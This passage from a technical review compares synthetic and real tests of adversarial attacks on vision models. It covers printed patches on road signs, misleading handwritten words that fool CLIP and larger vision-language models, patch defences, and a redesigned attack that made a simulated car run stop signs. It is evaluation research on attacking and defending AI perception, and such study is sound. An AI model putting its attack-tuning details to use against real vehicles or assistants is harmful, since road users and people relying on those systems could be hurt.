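The researchers checked the method with real patches in seven scenes. Three had road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the others had a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They printed each patch, attached it and photographed it from many positions, taking about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera's position in each photograph and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. They ran the same image classifier, a vision transformer, on the photographs and the renderings.

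They also tested a simpler method, a flat overlay, which geometrically transforms the patch image to match the view and pastes it onto the reconstruction of the unpatched scene. Both methods use the same background, so any difference in their results comes from how they draw the patch.

The printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time across all the photographs. *AdvScene* predicted 45.96%, and the overlay predicted 51.72%. The table gives the success rates by distance and viewing angle, where 0° is straight on.

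| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
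| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |

The overlay's overall success rate was only 6.5 points too high because larger errors in individual groups partly cancelled out. Its rate was too high in two of the eight groups and too low in the other six. In close views beyond 45°, the patch worked 59.85% of the time in the overlay but almost never when printed. With the groups weighted equally, the average absolute error was 19 points for the overlay and about 6 for the reconstruction.

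The researchers summarise agreement as 100% minus the difference between the two rates, which gives 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for the overlay. This measure gives high scores too easily when applied to all the photographs together. Someone who guessed 45% for every view, without looking at a patch, would score 99.74%. The rates within each group are much better evidence, and they clearly favour the reconstruction within three metres.

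Even within a group, printed and reconstructed patches with equal success rates may fool the model on different images. If the printed patch succeeds only in the first five of ten images and the reconstructed one only in the last five, both have a rate of 50%, but their results differ on every image. The researchers had matched pairs of images, so they could also have reported how often the two results agreed.

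### Close views and distant ones

The researchers say the overlay failed because it shows the patch as if it faced the camera, while a real patch looks squashed when seen at an angle. This explanation fits the results for close views but not the rest of the table. Between one and three metres, the printed patches worked best at angles beyond 45°, with a success rate of 66.89%.

The two groups may contain different objects. A rate as low as 0.19% requires more than 500 photographs, so it doesn't come from only a few. But with about 305 photographs per scene, they could all come from two or three of the seven scenes. If the patches in those scenes were unusually sensitive to angle, the result would be weaker evidence about close oblique views in general. A table of results by object would help show whether the low rate is due to such views in general or to those particular patches.

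Other benchmarks that draw patches onto photographs do not necessarily share the overlay's error. REAP, for example, fits each patch to the tilt of its sign. An accurate perspective transform should reproduce most of what happens to a flat patch at an angle, so REAP's patches may be closer to real ones than the overlay's were.

Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overestimated the patches' success rate. It predicted 42.17% in nearly frontal views, where the printed patches achieved 24.70%, and 34.79% at 15° to 45°, where they achieved 20.24%. Both predictions are about 1.7 times the real rate. The researchers suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances, where the agreement was better.

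This limits what the street scenes can show. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers three metres in about a fifth of a second, and its cameras usually see a roadside sign from much further away. The check also used a classifier and targeted attacks, while the street experiments used detectors and tried to make signs disappear. The envelope's lopsided shape has a simple geometric explanation and is probably real, but photographs provide little direct support for the success rates in the street scenes.

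### Geometry or lighting

The researchers also tested which of EOT's random transforms make a patch work from more positions. A patch made without any of them almost never succeeded away from the anchor view. Across viewing angles, a patch made with only geometric transforms, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, did nearly as well as one made with all the transforms. Patches made with only blur, noise and compression, or only a simulated loss of camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views. Across distances, the full set worked over a wider range than geometric transforms alone.

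Other work concludes that geometry matters most, but in REAP, lighting mattered much more than geometry. The two findings answer different questions, so they do not necessarily conflict.

*AdvScene* varied the transforms used to make the patch and tested every patch in the same way, so its results help an attacker prepare a patch for views that the anchor photograph doesn't show. Hingun and colleagues varied the transforms used to draw the patch during the test, which helps a benchmark designer judge which approximations will distort the score. *AdvScene* also tested classifiers of everyday objects, while Hingun and colleagues tested detectors of road signs.

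Each test also holds fixed the factor that matters less in its results. A reconstruction keeps the lighting of the original photographs. *AdvScene* lists changes in lighting, shadows and weather among the factors it leaves out, so a patch that would fail at dusk isn't penalised. REAP's photographs vary widely in lighting, but its geometric test only compares more and less exact ways of drawing a patch in a fixed view, so it can't show what happens when the camera moves 30 degrees to the side.

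The full set of transforms in the EOT comparison includes random changes in colour, brightness and contrast, but the researchers never tested these alone. Their experiment shows that geometry matters more than blur or camera resolution, but not whether it matters more than lighting.

A simulator such as CARLA can move both the sun and the camera, so a tester could use it to measure how much random geometric transforms and random lighting each help a patch keep working when the light or viewpoint changes. The tester would make four patches for the same object: one with random geometric transforms, one with random lighting, one with both and one with neither. They would then test all four while changing only the light, and again while changing only the viewpoint.

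## Other tests of synthetic against real images: misleading text and natural variation

Results on synthetic and real images differ less for misleading text than for patches on road signs. For ordinary variation between photographs, the difference depends on which kind of variation the synthetic test imitates.

### Attacks made of words

A typographic attack puts a misleading word in view of the camera. If someone writes "taxi" on a note and sticks it next to a clock, a model may label the picture "taxi". The attacker doesn't need an optimiser or access to the model.

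The attack works on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the lists for matching images and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its numbers with those for "a photo of a clock", "a photo of a taxi" and so on, and picks the closest. A picture of a clock that also contains the word "taxi" can end up close to the text "taxi".

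Larger vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA, connect a vision network to a language model and answer questions about pictures. LLaVA's vision network is one of OpenAI's CLIP networks.

### The same scenes with handwriting, without it and with digital text

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compares real and synthetic typographic attacks in the same scenes. Nine people took 1,162 photographs with their phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn".

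The researchers then made two edited versions of each photograph. In the covered version, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In the digital version, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard computer font, matching the colour of the ink. The object, note, light and camera are the same in all three versions. The covered version is also a control for the effect of a blank note by itself. Most models classified more than 97% of these pictures correctly.

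Each model had to choose between two labels, the object's name and the written word. The larger models received this as a multiple-choice question, which may help the attacker by suggesting the wrong answer. A model asked an open question could reply that the picture shows a clock with a note saying "taxi".

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models and 12 larger ones. The CLIP-type models' accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with misleading handwriting in the image, and 36 points lower with misleading digital text, than with the text covered.

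### How closely the digital attacks match the real ones

The researchers call synthetic attacks "a reliable proxy" for real ones. Part of their evidence is a count of how the two attacks turned out on each photograph, averaged over models:

| Result | CLIP-type models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks fail | 648 | 741 |
| Only the digital attack succeeds | 154 | 96 |
| Only the handwritten attack succeeds | 18 | 124 |
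| Both attacks succeed | 341 | 201 |

(The CLIP-type column includes only models with over 90% accuracy on the covered version, and it adds up to 1,161 because of rounding.)

For the CLIP-type models, the two attacks had the same result on

$$\frac{648+341}{1161}\approx 85\%$$

of the photographs. For the larger models, the figure is 942 out of 1,162, or 81%.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Handwritten attacks succeeded on 359 photographs (31%) for the CLIP-type models, and digital ones on 495 (43%). If the two results were unrelated, they would still agree on about $0.31\times0.43+0.69\times0.57\approx 53\%$ of the photographs. The same calculation gives about 61% for the larger models. The actual agreement rates of 85% and 81% are well above these chance levels, but less impressive than they first appear.

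Digital text misleads CLIP-type models more often than handwriting does, probably because a clean computer font is easier to read. The digital attack succeeded in 95% of the cases where handwriting did, while handwriting succeeded in only 69% of the cases where digital text did. Testing with digital text therefore overstates the failure rate but misses few of the real failures.

For the larger models, the overall success rates are close, at 28% for handwriting and 26% for digital text. This is partly because scenes where only the handwriting succeeds are offset by scenes where only the digital text does. Only 201 of the 325 successful handwritten attacks also succeeded digitally. A tester could use the digital version to estimate how often these models fail, but would miss more than a third of the scenes in which handwriting succeeds. Some of the disagreement may come from models that answer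 the same question differently on different runs. Testing the same photographs twice would measure this variation.

### Do the rankings agree?

The researchers also tested the models on RTA-100, an earlier collection of 1,000 real photographs of typographic attacks, so readers can compare the difference between real and synthetic attacks with the difference between two sets of real ones. The table gives accuracy for the ten CLIP-type models the paper highlights, with each model's training data in brackets.

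| Model | Handwritten | Digital | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP (WebLI) | 81.4% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336 (DataComp-1B) | 74.8% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B-32 (LAION-2B) | 74.7% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| ViT-L-14 (CommonPool) | 74.7% | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| ViT-bigG-14 (LAION-2B) | 70.9% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| ViT-B-16 (LAION-2B) | 69.2% | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| ViT-g-14 (LAION-2B) | 61.9% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
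| ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 40.1% | 26.6% | 36.9% |
| RN50 (OpenAI) | 36.6% | 22.4% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 33.9% | 26.4% | 39.9% |
| Average | 61.8% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

The squared rank differences between the handwritten and digital columns add up to 8.5, so Spearman's rank correlation is $1-51/990\approx 0.95$. The correlation between the handwritten photographs and RTA-100 is also 0.95, and between the digital version and RTA-100 it is 0.90. The digital version therefore matches the handwritten photographs' ranking of these models about as closely as a second set of real photographs does. This supports the researchers' claim better than the 85% agreement does. For the 12 larger models, the correlation between handwritten and digital results is also 0.95.

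Average accuracy is 12 points lower with digital text than with handwriting, but it also differs by 6 points between the two collections of real images. On road signs, attack success usually differed by more than 30 points between drawings and photographs.

The digital version is less reliable for comparing models with similar scores. ViT-B-32 and the CommonPool version of ViT-L-14 both score 74.68% on handwriting but differ by 12 points on digital text. The high correlations come partly from the wide spread of scores, which makes most of the models easy to rank.

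A model can also score high on this benchmark because it can't read the text in the image. Misleading text had almost no effect on thirteen CLIP-type models trained on small or medium-sized image collections. One scored 88.1% on the covered version, 89.8% with handwriting and 90.7% with digital text. These models are weaker classifiers overall, yet some are among the most robust CLIP-type models in the test. The average drop of 26 points includes them, so it understates the drop for capable models.

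The ability to read doesn't necessarily make a model vulnerable, however. Two versions of LLaVA have the same vision network but language models of different sizes. On images with misleading handwriting, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 58.4% and the one with 34 billion scored 84.9%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 96.8%.

### Why a word might survive better than a pattern

No experiment has compared a word and an optimised patch under the same changes, so any explanation is an inference. An optimised patch depends on a particular arrangement of colours that pushes one network towards a wrong answer, and printing, shade or distance can disturb that arrangement. A word works through its meaning, and a model that can read has already learned to recognise it in many fonts, sizes and colours. The attack therefore survives changes that a patch's designer would have to prepare for with expectation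 over transformation.

Two studies fit this explanation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced CLIP's weakness to particular attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between regions of an image. Some heads respond mostly to written words, and reducing their influence made CLIP more robust without retraining. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, found that 15 vision-language models read text almost perfectly but were poor at recognising its font style. If a model reads the word and largely ignores the style, replacing handwriting with a computer font should make little difference.

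Training on synthetic text also helps with real text. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, trained CLIP further on synthetic typographic attacks and then blended the new parameters with the old:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the blended model keeps most of the original model's abilities. Its accuracy on real typographic attacks was 41 points higher than the original's.

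The appearance of the text still matters in unusual cases. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They showed the images to ten people and six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The model figures below are for a prompt that explained the two layers.

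| Image size | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 94.0% to 99.7% |
| 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 95.0% to 100% |

The models could read the shaded phrase only when the image was too small to show the outlines. This shows that shrinking an image can change which word a model reads, an effect that a synthetic benchmark would miss if it drew every word crisply and at one size. The experiment did not test whether text makes a model misname an object.

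Evidence is mixed on whether telling models to ignore text works. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that such an instruction helped LLaVA-v1.5 on digital text. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question and saw almost no change. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), a digital sticker naming the wrong class reduced ImageNet accuracy to 48.31%. An instruction to ignore text helped when the researchers gave it to the vision network itself. The studies used different models and wording, so it is unclear which difference matters.

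*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites the match between synthetic and real text as a reason for testing word stickers on a household robot. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 episodes, but both the home and the stickers were simulated. *SCAM*'s results don't show that this rate would hold in a real home, because *SCAM* tested digital writing on a real note in a real photograph, which is a much smaller departure from reality than a simulated room.

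### Computer-made changes and natural variation

Researchers have also asked whether robustness to computer-made changes predicts robustness to natural variation, the ordinary differences between unedited photographs. The answer matters to anyone who treats a score on a synthetic test as a sign of general reliability.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included blur, noise, simulated weather and projected gradient descent attacks. The attacks' L∞ budgets were at most 2/255, half of what RobustBench allows on ImageNet.

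A more accurate classifier usually does better on every set of photographs, so a high score on a new set doesn't by itself indicate robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard ones. They define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

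If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard photographs usually score 68% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

For natural variation, Taori and colleagues relied mainly on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on synthetic corruptions was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. They conclude that current measures of synthetic robustness are at most weak predictors of natural robustness.

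The near-zero correlation is good evidence that resistance to attacks doesn't help on ImageNetV2. It is weaker evidence about natural variation in general, because hardly anything helped there. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness the paper mentions is 2.1 points. When effective robustness varies so little, measurement noise makes up more of the variation, and any correlation is harder to see.

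Results on video were different. The researchers grouped similar neighbouring frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each group. This is the natural variation most like an adversarial attack, since the frames differ only slightly. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were still, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version.

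### Synthetic blur and real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) came to the opposite conclusion. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared models' errors on these with their errors on synthetic blur. The table shows error rates for seven of their ten models. All except the larger network are versions of ResNet-50. AugMix combines simple edits of the training images, and DeepAugment distorts the images by passing them through deliberately damaged neural networks.

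| Model | Standard photographs | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more training data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

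The rank correlation between the two kinds of blur is about 0.94 across all ten models. But the synthetic test exaggerates the improvements, since the best method reduced errors by 20 points on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur. The smaller gain still looks like real robustness rather than better general accuracy, because the method made slightly more errors than the ordinary network on standard photographs.

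The same method also reduced the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 drawings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. However, classifiers trained on shop fronts in North America had about twice the error rate on shop fronts in France, and none of the image-editing methods made much difference. The error rate on the French images was 56.7% with ordinary training and between 55.4% and 59.3% with the image-editing methods.

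The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues compared an average over many corruptions with photographs that differ from the originals in no particular way, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared blur with blur. Taori and colleagues also say that robustness to specific synthetic changes may predict robustness to specific natural ones. In their own analysis of ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. These results suggest that a synthetic test is useful when it imitates the change that will cause problems in practice, so blurring a photograph of a bakery in Texas won't show how a classifier handles a bakery in Lyon.

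### What large training sets change

Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training data was the only approach that improved robustness to several kinds of natural variation, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNetV2, one group of models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of only 1.5 points, and a network trained on 300 million other images had a slightly negative effective robustness.

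On ImageNet-R, training on Instagram images reduced one network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not be a fair test, because Instagram has many pictures of drawings and other artwork, which ImageNet deliberately left out. The Instagram-trained network may therefore have seen similar pictures in training. The same doubt applies to CLIP and other models trained on huge collections from the web, because testers often can't tell which kinds of picture are new to these models.

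Training on captioned web images also introduces weaknesses that the older tests don't cover. None of the corruptions in these two studies involves a misleading word, so a CLIP-type model could do well on all of them and still classify a clock as a taxi when the word "taxi" appears in the image.

### Photographs chosen because one model failed

Unedited photographs can still make a biased benchmark if they are chosen because a model misclassified them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). It has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which the widely used network ResNet-50 misclassified. They are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody altered them.

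The researchers downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they limited how often the same confusion could appear, and then picked clear, correctly labelled images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those.

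People can still recognise about 90% of the images, by the researchers' estimate. The scores of models from that period were far lower:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ten times more training data | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
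| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram training | 45.4% |

ResNet-50's score had to be close to zero because the researchers kept only photographs that it got wrong. The 2.2% therefore doesn't mean that it fails on 98% of difficult photographs.

This also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, with 50 in common. If a tester keeps only the 100 that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, even though they were equally accurate on the full set. Keeping B's failures instead would reverse the result. A new design can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A just by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. APRICOT's fixed patches give newer detectors a similar advantage.

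Quirks of ResNet-50 can't fully explain why these photographs are hard, because AlexNet, an older and far less accurate network, scores only 1.8% on them. If the photographs merely exposed those quirks, AlexNet should have classified a fair number of them correctly. They must also have features that make them hard for many networks, such as an unusual background or an object that fills little of the frame.

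Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy on standard photographs and accuracy on ImageNet-A changed sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on standard photographs scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on standard photographs came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. On natural test sets not filtered this way, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models recovered it more slowly.

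Rapid progress on ImageNet-A may therefore partly reflect how its creators chose the photographs. Such a test would be fairer if its creators filtered the photographs with several models of different designs and then left those models out of the comparison.

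## What counts as a successful attack: from one image to a whole system

Changing a benchmark's scoring rule can change its conclusion even if the images, attack and model outputs stay the same. A rule made for single photographs can also mislead when the model is part of a car, whose camera captures each sign many times before the car has to stop.

### From attack success to missed signs

If $m$ is the share of objects a detector misses without a patch, a reader can estimate the false negative rate (FNR) from the attack success rate (ASR), which leaves those objects out:

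$$\text{FNR with patch}\approx m+(1-m)\times\text{ASR}$$

In REAP-S, the undefended Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of unpatched signs, and the small patch had an ASR of 39.2%. The formula gives $0.202+0.798\times0.392\approx 51.5\%$, and Hingun and colleagues report an FNR of 50.5%. The estimate assumes that a sign missed without the patch is also missed with it. The difference could come from the patch helping the detector find about one in twenty of those signs, or from averaging over sign classes. The patch accounts for only about 31 of the 51 points, so the FNR alone overstates the damage it did.

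PADetBench calculates ASR from overall recall. On the same REAP-S row, its formula gives $1-49.5/79.8\approx 38\%$, almost the same as REAP's 39.2%. The two rates differ more when a patch helps the detector. The adversarially trained DINO found more signs with the small patch than without it, and its ASR is 0.1% under REAP's rule and about −5% under PADetBench's. REAP's rule counts only signs that the detector found without the patch and missed with it, while PADetBench's formula measures the net change in recall.

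### Moving the confidence threshold

Both rates also depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose a detector gives ten unpatched signs confidence scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and a patch lowers every score by 0.20.

| Threshold | Found without patch | Found with patch | ASR | FNR with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 43% | 60% |
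| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 90% |

The patch hides three signs at every threshold, but its attack success rate (ASR) rises from 30% to 75% as the threshold increases because fewer signs are included in the calculation. A high threshold can therefore make a patch look powerful.

Mean average precision (mAP) avoids this by averaging over thresholds, but it can rank detectors differently. The next table shows the relative drop the patch causes in recall and in mAP, calculated by applying PADetBench's formula to REAP's published results for its 100-class version.

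| Undefended detector | Small patch, recall | Small patch, mAP | Large patch, recall | Large patch, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 12% | 19% | 48% | 75% |
| YOLOF | 19% | 21% | 67% | 65% |
| DINO | 21% | 11% | 57% | 42% |

With the small patch, DINO is the most affected detector by recall and the least affected by mAP. With the large patch, Faster R-CNN goes from least affected to most affected. One likely reason is that recall depends on a single threshold, which Hingun and colleagues chose for each detector using unpatched images. A patch that pushes many correct detections just below that threshold sharply reduces recall, but mAP can stay fairly high if those detections still score above most of the false ones.

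Lian and colleagues prefer recall for physical attacks because it directly measures how often the detector misses objects, which is what the attacker wants. Recall is a sensible choice for a system that runs at one fixed threshold, but mAP is more useful for comparing detectors whose users will each choose their own threshold.

### A box that still shows a person

Overlap rules can also exaggerate an attack's success. Detection benchmarks usually require a predicted box to overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a patch can break one box around a pedestrian into several small ones, or leave a single box around the person's upper body. Both count as misses, even though a car would probably still brake for the pedestrian.

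Under a stricter proposed rule, an attack hides a person only if no predicted box touches the person's true box. The score is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person.

The first part of this rule makes success harder, but the second makes it easier in crowded scenes. If a patch has an independent 10% chance of hiding each person, it succeeds on 10% of images with one person and 41% of images with five. The strict overlap rule can also miss real failures in a crowd, because a neighbour's box may touch the hidden person's box. Reporting the share of people hidden as well as the share of images where the attack succeeds would separate these effects.

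### Finding the patch and protecting the person

Many defences find a patch and paint over it before the image reaches the detector. Some studies have judged these defences only by how accurately they find the patch, but the pedestrian benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* shows why that accuracy is a poor measure of how well they protect the detector.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but ASR was lowest when NutNet protected the detectors, even though NutNet was only average at locating patches. This can happen because a defence can remove a patch without locating it precisely. If it paints over the whole patch and an equal area of background, its IoU is only 50%, but the patch is gone.

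However, the gap in protection is small when measured by average precision for people. The table shows the three best defences. The worst result is the lowest across all combinations of attack and detector.

| Defence | With patches, average | With patches, worst | Without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | n/a | 92.7% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
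| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |

NutNet has the best worst-case result, but it also removes parts of ordinary images. In a weighted average of the first and last columns, it beats NAPGuard only if more than about 85% of images contain a patch. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

The assessment of a defence also depends on whether it is judged by improvement or by final performance. Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, did less damage than others even without a defence. Undefended detectors had an average precision of 71% to 73% against the two natural-looking patches, compared with 34% to 44% against three others. The researchers conclude that defences perform poorly against natural-looking patches because average precision improves only slightly. But for five of the six defences in this comparison, final average precision was higher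 against both natural-looking patches than against any of the others. The defences do struggle to remove natural-looking patches, but a user would still be safer facing one of them.

Two of the 11 defences are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the patches stay within a stated size and number. Against one patch from a particular attack, the certified defences reached an average precision of about 70%, while NutNet reached 86% to 87%. This comparison does not account for the guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

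For a physical test, the researchers printed 30 patches and took 540 frames at three distances, five light levels and various angles. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away, and the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on. NAPGuard still worked well, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. With only 18 frames per patch, the test can show broad trends but not how a single patch behaves in specific conditions.

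The ranking of the defences changes again under adaptive attacks. PAD stayed fairly robust, while SAC, an older defence, was easy to bypass. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, even though DIFFender did much worse on the fixed patches.

The researchers attribute the robustness of PAD and DIFFender to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make useful gradients hard to compute. That is a weak reason to trust these defences, since Athalye and colleagues broke several others that had looked robust for the same reason. The benchmark's supplement describes an indirect attack on PAD that makes the patch resemble its surroundings, but a stronger search might do better.

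### A missed frame and a missed stop

A car's software usually tracks objects across frames. It starts tracking a sign after detecting it in several frames in a row and drops it only after missing it several times in a row. A patch can therefore hide a sign in many frames without affecting the car's driving.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with stop signs. They printed patches from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car that missed the sign at those rates and had its own tracking, planning and braking software. The simulation was closed-loop, so the car's actions affected what it saw next.

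None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h). The researchers found this surprising because one attack, RP2, had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2. Their own measurements suggest that this figure was never good evidence of a strong attack:

| Distance | Frames missed without patch | Frames missed with patch |
|---|---|---|
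| 4 to 5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15 to 20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25 to 45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

YOLOv2 never detected even the unpatched sign beyond 20 metres, so that sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Counting only frames in which the detector would find the sign without the patch would have avoided this error. Between 10 and 25 metres, the patch made the sign slightly easier to detect.

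In other cases, the attack worked only at distances that did not affect braking. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under an attack called SIB, YOLOv3 detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was still tracking it when it had to brake.

### Redesigning the attack for a moving car

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks, which they call SysAdv. The first changes how sign sizes are sampled when the attack is optimised. Earlier attacks used expectation over transformation with every sign size equally likely, but a camera on an approaching car records many more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one.

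A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with width $s=Lf/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at a steady speed $v$, taking $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size $s$ is

$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\Big(D_0-\frac{Lf}{s}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta Lf}{v s^2}.$$

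The camera therefore records four times as many frames around a width of 50 pixels as around 100. SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions.

The second change restricts the attack to distances between the point where the sign first becomes detectable and the car's minimum braking distance, since hiding the sign after that is too late.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in an average of 72% of trials, across six combinations of attack, detector and speed with ten trials each. The rate was 20% with only the first change and 28% with only the second. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 62.3% of frames, less than the original RP2 figure of 71.2% on YOLOv2, but it made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 miles per hour.

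The earlier attacks did cause failures in some settings. When the simulated car braked more gently, it had to start braking farther from the sign, where attacks tend to work better. The original attack on YOLOv5 then made the car run the sign in up to half of the trials, depending on the tracking software. An adversarial T-shirt from earlier research caused collisions with a simulated pedestrian in 47% of trials, and the redesign raised that to 82%.

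The simulation may also have underestimated the earlier attacks, because it treated the detector missing the sign as an independent random event in each frame. One of the trackers drops an object only after 40 misses in a row. If an attack causes independent misses in 60% of frames, the chance of 40 in a row is about one in a billion. But real frames taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same, so misses are likely to come in long runs.

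Later studies have started to measure such runs directly. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports how many consecutive frames an attack works for, and *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) scores attacks by how badly they disrupt the tracker. Closed-loop tests are still uncommon, and *AD$^2$* (2026) describes such research on end-to-end driving models as very limited.

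Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite the stop-sign simulation as a reason for testing real hardware. They used small research cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. Their attacks altered the camera's images, interfered with the car's software or projected false lane lines onto the road, so the results can't show whether a printed patch would work.

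### Patched signs and production cars

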